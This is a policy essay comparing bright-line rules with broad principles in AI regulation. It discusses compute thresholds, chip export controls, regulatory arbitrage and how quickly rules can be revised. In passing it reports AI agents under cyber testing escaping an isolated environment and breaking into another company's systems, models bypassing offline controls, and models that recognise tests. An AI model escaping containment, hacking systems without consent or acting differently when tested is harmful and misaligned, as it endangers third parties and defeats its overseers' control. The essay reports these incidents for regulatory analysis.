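Schuett and colleagues expect rules to cost less to enforce, mainly because officials don't have to decide each case from scratch or because nobody disputes what good behaviour would have been. A California lawsuit shows how much the parties can dispute when the law is broad.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law.

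Neither law specifies how to test an AI agent. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI answers that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A court may therefore have to decide what OpenAI could have foreseen and what precautions a careful company would have taken.

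If the law had instead banned cyber evaluations on machines with any route to the internet, the state would only have had to prove that a route existed, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline.

A long case also needs a large penalty to be worth bringing. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. (A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.)

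However, someone would have had to think of the internet rule before July. Legislators worried about chatbots and bioweapons might have written a clear rule about something else. California's broad laws gave the attorney general grounds to sue over an event that no AI statute had anticipated, and he sued about four months after it happened. It is not yet clear whether he will win.

### Treating companies alike

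A rule should apply the same way to a company the regulator likes and one it doesn't. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) links rules with deciding cases without looking closely at the details of each dispute. An official who checks only a number has little opportunity to favour anyone. Schuett and colleagues warn that principles can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions.

The case for bright-line rules is stronger in an industry with a handful of prominent companies, because even an honest official would find it hard to show that a discretionary decision about one of them owed nothing to politics. At the end of September 2026, executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google met President Trump to sign a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", and many of those at the meeting had been guests at a White House state dinner the week before, according to CBS News' *California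 attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

But identical treatment can be unfair or unsafe when companies differ. Under a bright-line rule, a developer with excellent security and a long record of candour would face the same limit as one that had hidden its failures. Schuett and colleagues note that principles let a regulator take a company's compliance history into account.

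### Acting with a small staff

A regulator with few specialists can still enforce a bright-line rule, because it only has to compare a number with a limit. It can also act quickly, without first having to win an argument about safety. Officials may be more willing to stop a product worth billions if they can point to a published limit the legislature chose than if they must personally judge that a model is too dangerous.

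The emergency power in ARI's blueprint shows why speed matters. Senior federal officials could halt a developer's activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and three days is very little time to assemble an expert case about an unfamiliar model.

ARI wants developers to write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks in advance. If people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt until they settle it. This bright line governs what happens during a disagreement, so no one has to know the right safeguard to apply it. Developers usually gain when such disputes drag on, but under this rule they would lose.

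An agency with too few experts to judge a safety case probably also can't write a good test or notice when one has stopped working, which weakens this argument. ARI wants permanent federal teams to test models and examine developers' practices, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. It doesn't rely on simple rules to make up for a weak agency.

### Can a company reinterpret the line?

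Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to interpret their duties leniently. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how this can happen even when everyone is reading the same document.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent behavior such as deception and the sabotage of safety research. Chief executive Sam Altman said a new model was the company's first in that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards.

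OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk accompanied long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement.

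The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company should clarify an ambiguous rule before the release that depends on it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous.

Violations of SB 53 can lead to penalties in the millions of dollars, but there has been no public ruling on the complaint. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general, but not this complaint. News reports on the November lawsuit don't mention the complaint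 either.

A clearer clause would have prevented this argument. If the framework had read "Any model we classify as high in cyber risk must have safeguards A, B and C before release", Altman's statement would nearly have settled the matter. But OpenAI would have had a strong reason not to classify the model as high. A bright line that depends on a company's own classification can discourage caution, so somebody else has to classify the model.

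*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's next complaint, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. This complaint is easier to check than the last because anyone can see whether a company has published a document, although lawyers may still argue about which document it promised and by when.

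### When the company changes the promise

Clear wording does not stop a company from rewriting its own commitment. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

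Anthropic made this change openly. It may have had to replace the old pledge because the pledge was too clear to reinterpret. ARI claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented them. ARI is again arguing for its own proposal, but the Anthropic case supports its general point.

A reasonable defence of the change is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful developer may build the same dangerous capability a few months later. This argument against a promise by one company is much weaker if the same rule binds every leading developer.

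Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want something like bright-line rules. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he called on the whole industry to slow its progress and asked Washington to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they find. Constantin notes that much of what he described had been binding in the EU since August 2025. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI moved in a similar direction after the attack on Hugging Face, asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed.

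The best reply to this argument is that governments face commercial pressure too. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and budget projections that credit this money with helping to turn a state deficit into a surplus. A legislature in that position may also want to relax a rule that has begun to cost money. It would have to vote in public, which makes quiet changes harder but doesn't prevent it from weakening the rule.

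### Lines on means and lines on conduct

The argument that fixed requirements go out of date is that the link between obeying a rule and being safe changes over time. This hardly applies to some bright lines, because they forbid the harm itself. The first rule in this table comes from a proposed treaty, and the others are illustrations.

| Bright line | What it restricts | What could make it go out of date |
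|---|---|---|
| No training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP | Means | More efficient training, or more computation in use |
| No release of a model that scores above 40 per cent on Test V | A measured capability | Leaked questions, a new harness, models that recognise the test |
| No release of a model that can copy itself to outside computers without permission | A capability | Unreliable tests of that ability, or new tools after release |
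| No AI system may have authority to launch a nuclear weapon | Conduct | Officers who approve whatever the system recommends |
| No developer's agent may break into a computer without the owner's consent | An outcome | Very little |

The last rule would have made sense before language models existed, and will make sense whatever replaces them. It doesn't rely on a proxy that better training methods could make less accurate. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly have broken it. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

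However, an official can prove a breach of this rule only after the break-in. That may be soon enough for theft, where a heavy fine makes the next company more careful, but it would be too late for a pandemic. To prevent such a harm, the law has to cover models that *would* cause it, so somebody must predict what a model will do. That requires tests, which go out of date. The third rule in the table could keep its wording for decades while the accepted way of checking compliance changed every year.

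Taken literally, an absolute rule such as "Do not deploy a system that helps a novice make a biological weapon" could ban nearly every general-purpose model, since each may have some small chance of helping somebody. If the drafters add "material" or "reasonably likely", the rule may last, but it is no longer a bright line because officials need judgement to apply it.

Ordinary words in a bright-line rule can also go out of date. A ban on *deploying* systems that attack other companies might not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test. ARI's blueprint partly addresses this by counting a developer's internal use as deployment, and its emergency power also covers development.

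The argument that fixed requirements go out of date applies fully to rules about means. For rules about capability, it applies mostly to the evidence needed to enforce them and only slightly to the prohibition itself. It barely affects rules about observable conduct, which are durable and easy to enforce but are often triggered late. The nuclear rule avoids that problem, because an inspector could in principle check who has the authority to launch before anyone uses it.

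### Who is asking for bright lines?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI conduct and capability, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. Its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval, but it left the final list to governments.

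By the autumn of 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. The companies' accord with the White House isn't a substitute, since it is voluntary and, according to CBS, commits them to "robust internal controls", a broad principle rather than a bright line. Broad support for the red-lines campaign can also be misleading. People can easily agree that AI must not copy itself out of human control, but they still have to agree on how to test for that ability and who may inspect a rival country's models.

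MIRI's proposed treaty would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP to stop anyone from building superhuman AI before people know how to control it. This cap has all the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but it has one large advantage as a rule between states.

A government that receives another country's safety case for a new model can't easily tell an honest error from a deception, and it can't appeal to a regulator that both sides trust. A thorough check might require access to the model's weights, which the other side would regard as a national secret. A limit that can be checked by counting avoids much of this difficulty. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads without requiring either to judge whether the other's nuclear policy was safe.

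AI chips are also countable. A common type of chip manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so one chip would need about 79 years to perform 10^24:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds.

A thousand chips would need about a month for the training run, and a hidden site with 100 would need more than nine months. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has, and where they are, can therefore calculate the most training it could do in a given time, without seeing a model.

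Counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so the treaty would need further monitoring. Faster chips also shorten all these times. If the two sides can't agree to lower the limit as training methods improve, the rule would permit what it was supposed to prevent, even if it were well enforced.

ARI describes the approach in its blueprint as "rules-based", and the blueprint covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But the regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

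The blueprint sets few fixed numbers for safety itself. Developers would write their own frameworks for five areas of risk, including biological and other weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Each framework would need thresholds, based on test results or the model's behaviour, at which the developer must respond. Unlike under SB 53, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks, decide whether each framework met them and raise them over time. According to ARI, no existing American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

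According to ARI's essay, the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published their own blueprints. In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to act immediately. But the president signed an order against state AI safety laws in 2025 and has resisted calls to slow development.

### What if the line is clear but wrong?

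A clear rule can make a danger last longer. Companies design their products and compliance departments around it, and a developer that has met the official limit can tell a court that it did what the law required. Officials who have enforced the rule for years may be reluctant to admit that it never worked. Some rulebooks still required people to change their passwords every 90 days long after experts had turned against the practice, even though the rule was easy to drop.

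ARI's idea of a floor that never falls should stop developers from weakening their commitments, but it could also preserve a required safeguard that turned out to be useless. ARI allows the regulator to relax technical standards as long as the public keeps the same margin of safety, but it is hard to judge with any confidence whether the margin is the same. Two other features would help more. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and ARI says that following federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under other laws.

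Sunstein suggests letting officials and private citizens soften a rule when it produces bad results. This is sensible in many fields, but GPT-5.3-Codex shows the danger of letting frontier developers do the same. In that case, OpenAI interpreted its own framework in a way that softened a requirement it thought didn't fit. A legislature could let the regulator grant published exceptions without letting developers make their own.

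Whether a bright-line rule's predictability justifies its poorer fit depends on how well regulators would enforce the alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bright line identifies 80 per cent of dangerous releases and the regulator stops every one it identifies. A broad duty would cover 95 per cent if officials always applied it correctly, but in 30 per cent of those cases developers delay the officials or persuade them not to act. The duty then stops only 66.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.70), so the bright line works better at first.

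If technical change reduces the rule's 80 per cent by 15 percentage points a year, the rule loses this advantage after about 11 months. If a weaker regulator succeeds in only 40 per cent of the cases the duty covers, the duty stops 38 per cent, and the ageing rule remains better for almost three years. The example ignores harmless models that either approach would block, but it shows that a weak regulator may do better with a somewhat outdated rule and that a strong one has less reason to accept it.

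A bright-line rule's predictability is most useful when crossing the line would do irreversible harm, when outsiders can observe a breach before that harm occurs, and when nobody has a good reason to go near the line. A ban on giving AI systems authority over nuclear weapons meets these conditions well. A maximum score on a biology test is a poor fit, because useful medical models will come close to the limit and the meaning of the score will change.

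## How can developers stay outside a bright line, and can this be prevented?

A company that knows exactly where a bright line is also knows how to stay outside it. It may do so by evasion, by arbitrage or by accident. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports half that amount is evading the EU's threshold, which is unlawful. One that stops a run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the duties is practising regulatory arbitrage, which is generally lawful. A third may stop at the same point because it has run out of money or because the model is good enough, which is ordinary engineering.

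The second and third developers could produce identical models and differ only in their reasons, so the useful test is whether each would have made the same choice without the rule.

| Route | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below a number | Ending a training run at 99 per cent of the threshold | Lawful |
| Splitting an activity or company | Two subsidiaries each pay for half the research | Lawful, unless the law adds them together |
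| Relabelling | Calling a new model an update | Lawful if the label is defensible, unlawful if it is false |
| Moving to another jurisdiction | Training in a country without a threshold | Usually lawful, but some laws apply wherever the company sells the model |
| Keeping a model for internal use | Using it only for the company's own research | Lawful where duties begin at release |
| Replacing the counted input | Using more computation after training, or distilling a larger model | Lawful, and often just good engineering |

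Internal use is a bigger gap in the rules than it may seem. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model only to make money on the financial markets. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

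### The American limits on AI chips

The best-documented case in AI concerns chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that the rule covered a chip only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power (trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each).

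Because the rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, a designer could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the transfer speed, which mattered less to customers. Its A100 chip transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, while the A800, which went on sale in November 2022, transferred it at 400. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the A800's other main specifications were virtually unchanged. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its stronger H100. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, Reuters reported that the H800's transfer speed was about half the H100's, though Nvidia wouldn't confirm the details.

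SemiAnalysis says the two chips performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as legally developed. Nvidia had no obvious reason to slow down its own chips other than to stay within the export limits, which makes this a clear case of arbitrage.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its technical report of December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, a third of the EU's threshold. A company that can't easily buy chips has good reason to use less computation, whatever European law requires. V3 therefore seems to have stayed below the threshold through ordinary engineering, although the chips it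 ran on were a product of regulatory arbitrage.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS had concluded that additional chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the transfer speed criterion and made a processing score of 4,800 enough on its own to restrict a chip. Nvidia told investors the same day that the new rules covered the A800 and H800, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted.

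BIS also tried to stop buyers from getting around the 4,800 threshold by combining many smaller chips. It added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. A data-centre chip that scores only 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. Exporters could sell a middle tier of weaker chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an answer. The rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres, so a marketing decision can affect a chip's legal status.

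Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a density of about 2.9, and the middle tier for chips of that density began at a score of 2,400. The H20 scored 2,368 by its published specifications, 1.3 per cent below the line. But it could read its memory faster than the H100 could, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, which helps a great deal when a model is answering questions. Nvidia had made up for some of the lost processing power with memory speed, which the 2023 criteria didn't include.

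The United States restricted the H20 in 2025 and then allowed some sales from August, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to review applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The limits now covered memory speed, but they were high enough to include the H200, a successor to the H100.

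That relaxation was a political choice, not another workaround. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from that generation for the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not publicly explain why. China has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips.

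### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could avoid the chip limits by renting computing time abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres in the region supplied computation to China. BIS's 2023 rule had already mentioned foreign data centres and purchases through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS had also advised, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

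In November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at this practice. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million points of processing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to such a data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share resources or workloads count together, and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

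The new limit is also a bright line. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips would need about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to perform 10^25. A Chinese developer might rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. If all the chips worked on one training run, the rule would add them together. If the chips in each data centre were used separately to answer customers' questions, the data centres might count as ten small suppliers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, which gives some customers a reason to describe their work as a recommender system.

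BIS now says that supplying computation to Chinese companies in this way has been unlawful since 2023. If BIS is right, companies that thought they were practising arbitrage were breaking the rule. They could reply that BIS had advised otherwise. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Whether a company engaged in evasion or arbitrage can therefore remain in dispute for years after it acted.

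The chip case shows how quickly engineers can redesign a product to get around a numerical limit, but AI developers probably have less incentive to do so. Chip exporters stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. A developer that crosses a compute threshold usually has to test its model and write reports, which costs far less.

### French companies and German cars

Milder duties can also change behaviour. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French companies between 1995 and 2007. Many French labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, applied once a company had 50 employees. Far more companies had just under 50 employees than a smooth distribution of sizes would produce, and the number dropped sharply at 50. The economists estimated that the laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

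If a rule applies to companies with 50 or more employees, a company can stay outside it through arbitrage, by not hiring a fiftieth person, or through illegal evasion, by employing 52 people and reporting 49. If companies report their own figures, both behaviours produce a cluster just below the threshold, so the cluster alone can't show how much of the behaviour is unlawful.

Volkswagen's emissions software is a clear case of evasion. The US Environmental Protection Agency alleged in September 2015 that the software recognised an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

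Nvidia made chips that were below the limit and said so, whereas Volkswagen hid the fact that its cars were above the emissions limit. American law also banned "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's, so the government didn't have to rely only on the emissions limit.

Lawmakers could write a similar ban for AI, forbidding developers to give evaluators a different version from the one customers use, or to train a model to behave better when it detects a test. Regulators could check by testing the public version without warning. But a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and a ban on deliberate deception wouldn't cover that. The law would also need to require developers to look for such behaviour and report it.

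### Has any developer limited training to avoid a threshold?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer limiting a training run to stay below an AI threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, but they don't name a company that has done so.

One explanation is that the leading developers would have to give up too much. A French company just under an employee threshold can stay there by hiring one fewer person, but to stay below the EU's computation threshold, xAI would have had to train Grok 4 with a fiftieth of the computation it used. Staying below makes more sense for a smaller developer whose next model would only just exceed the threshold.

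Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close enough to the EU's threshold to raise the question of whether it stayed below deliberately. However, Alibaba had already released a model with 72 billion parameters in November 2023, shortly before EU negotiators agreed on the threshold, so the threshold isn't needed to explain the model's size. Alibaba could still have limited the amount of training data because of the threshold, but nothing public suggests that it did.

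Outsiders would struggle to detect the practice even if it were fairly common. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 95 per cent of the threshold compute could be estimated at anywhere from 43 to 209 per cent, which would make a cluster of models just below the threshold hard to see.

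There are also too few models to show whether developers are deliberately stopping just below the threshold. If 60 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of the threshold to ten times the threshold, about three would fall between 80 and 100 per cent of it by chance. If two more developers deliberately stopped there, the number would rise to five, but chance alone would produce five or more almost 20 per cent of the time. The French study had far more data because it could use records of a whole country's companies.

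Better data would still not show why a developer stayed below the line, since chip shortages, budgets and release dates also limit training runs. Internal messages could show that lawyers had asked for a lower compute figure, but outsiders would normally see them only after a leak, a lawsuit or a report from an employee.

### Adding up computation and companies

Several laws already count fine-tuning together with the original training, so a developer can't stay below the line by calling the last stage a separate project. But somebody has to define what belongs in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that don't have obvious answers:

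- If a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, does the lost computation count?
- Does an experimental technique count if it didn't improve the model?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that computation count as training?
- If a large model designs a more efficient architecture, does a small model built on it inherit the large model's status?

Whether a law applies can depend on what counts as training compute. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its final model and another 3 × 10^24 on a failed stretch of training is above the EU's threshold only if the failed stretch counts. American states could also count compute differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not. Detailed definitions would settle such cases, but they would also give companies more boundaries to work around.

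If a developer splits its work among affiliated companies to stay under a threshold, a rule can address this by counting the companies together. The United States restricts exports to companies on certain lists, and some of those companies have formed affiliates to trade under other names, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies own at least 50 per cent. Their shares are added together, so two listed owners with 30 per cent each are enough.

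The 50 per cent test is another bright line. A single listed owner can keep its stake at 49 per cent and still have great influence, for instance through contracts or loans. The government suspended the rule in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

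### Designating models below the threshold

A regulator with the power to designate models can regulate one that stays below the training-compute threshold, whatever the reason. In the EU, according to Bullock and colleagues' *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users, among other things. A developer can't escape designation by training a model less and giving it more time to think, the combination that *The Inference Gap* warns about, because test results count however the model achieved them.

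The Commission doesn't have to prove motive to designate a model. It can treat a model that was deliberately kept small the same as one that is small because its engineers were clever. The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can't be sure it will stay outside the law. Models that a developer never releases may escape designation, because the Commission may not know about them.

Legislators can instead write the law to also cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. That clause would have kept such a model within the law even if a more efficient method had brought its training below the threshold. After objections that the bill would stifle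 innovation, legislators dropped the clause and added a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million.

The change gave the final version of SB 1047 the same weakness as the 2022 chip rule, because a model had to meet both the compute and the cost conditions. Once computation became cheap enough, a developer could have trained a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP without the bill covering it. The bill also let developers estimate the cost themselves, as long as the estimate was reasonable. Connecting the conditions with "or", as the 2023 chip rule did, gives developers fewer ways to avoid a rule but covers more harmless products.

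### When one company modifies another's model

A company can avoid a large training run by starting from someone else's model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Llama 3's largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training without becoming a provider, although a model trained from scratch with that amount would exceed the EU's threshold.

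If three companies modified a model in turn, each adding slightly less than a third of the original computation, they would almost double the total without any of them crossing the line, unless the Commission treated their work as a single project. SB 1047 would instead have set the line at a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of more than $10 million. A fixed amount is easier to apply when nobody knows how much computation the original took, but it goes out of date.

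Both approaches miss small changes with large effects. Further training that uses a tiny fraction of the original computation can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A lower limit would catch more of these changes but would also cover thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. For dangerous changes, regulating how developers release the weights makes more sense than counting what each user does afterwards.

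### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a spending trigger that would apply the law to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Once the law covers a company, all its relevant activities come under supervision, including small models, internal use and the protection of secret methods.

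A law that covers developers rather than individual models closes several of the routes in the table. OpenAI couldn't have kept o1-mini outside such a law by using less computation, because the law would already have covered OpenAI. A developer also gains little by calling a new model an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report any major new capability or danger at regular intervals, whichever model it appears in. The regulator then doesn't have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

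A company that spends $2.4 billion a year could still stay below the limit by dividing the spending equally among three subsidiaries, at $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. A sudden division would also be conspicuous because so few companies are near the frontier.

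Companies that cooperate without common ownership are harder to deal with. One could produce the training data, another could train the model and a third could build the tools around it. Each might have a sound business reason for specialising. A law could add up their spending on joint projects, but somebody would have to decide which contracts make a project joint.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider under-inclusion a more worrying objection than accounting tricks. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and prices stay the same, a model that costs $1 billion to train now will cost about $37 million in three years. A small company could then build something dangerous while spending far less than the limit. They admit they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers need special supervision, because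 new kinds of risk are likely to appear with them first.

A law could combine the two approaches by covering a whole company once it has trained a single model with 10^26 FLOP. This would cover a company that spends little but trains one very large model, including all its smaller models. However, it would bring back the difficulty of counting computation, at least for the first model.

### Do goal-based duties escape the problem?

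A developer can't avoid a duty not to help novices make biological weapons by trimming a training run or slowing a chip, because the duty applies however the model got its ability. Supporters of goal-based duties are right about this.

But a law also has to specify who owes the duty, and it often does so with a number. In the EU, for example, whether a developer must assess and mitigate systemic risk depends mainly on the 10^25 threshold. A developer that stays below the threshold and avoids designation escapes this duty, however well lawmakers have worded it. Developers can also escape a duty by moving to another country or using a model only internally.

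An open goal also lets a company choose the interpretation that suits it. "Material help" means more help than some baseline, and a company might use the best model already available as that baseline. If it allows each new model to raise the share of novices who succeed by up to 5 percentage points, five successive models could each add 4 points and comply, yet together raise the share by 20 points. California and New York avoid one version of this problem because their exclusion for publicly available information doesn't count what other foundation models provide.

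OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on how a company reads the text. A company can adopt a reading in good faith, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did. If the regulator later rejects that reading, the company can say the text was unclear.

A developer can also choose favourable evidence. Suppose a model exceeds the limit, but a small trial has a 20 per cent chance of showing otherwise. A developer that runs five independent trials has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable result (1 − 0.8^5). It could include a favourable trial in its safety case and leave out the rest without stating anything false.

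Developers can also stay outside a bright line by not testing for what would put them inside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law that applied only to models with known dangerous properties would give developers a perverse incentive not to look for those properties. A goal-based duty creates a similar incentive if the regulator can prove a breach only with evidence the developer has collected. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, because missing evidence then counts against the developer.

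A regulator can restrict these choices by fixing the comparison in advance and requiring developers to register each trial before it starts and report every result. Independent testers could repeat the most important trials. These requirements are prescriptive, so companies may look for ways around them too. But a developer that hides four unfavourable trials would be breaking a clear reporting rule, and the regulator could prove it without first deciding what "material" means.

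## How quickly can a prescriptive rule be revised?

An outdated number or test does little harm if somebody can replace it quickly. The speed depends partly on the procedure the law requires for a revision.

The table shows how long several procedures take. The last column shows how much the largest training run would grow in that time, at the fivefold yearly rate Epoch found.

| Procedure | Example | Time | Growth of the largest run |
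|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency agency order | American ban on a class of opioids, 2018 | 39 days | 1.2 times |
| Official guidance | EU guidelines on general-purpose models, 2025 | About 3 months | 1.5 times |
| Delegated act | A change to the EU's compute threshold | 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | 1.5 to 2.2 times |
| Statutory amendment | The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, 2025–26 | 8 months | 3 times |
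| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose models, 2024–25 | 9 months | 3.5 times |
| Technical standard | The first EU standard for high-risk AI, 2023–26 | 41 months | About 240 times |

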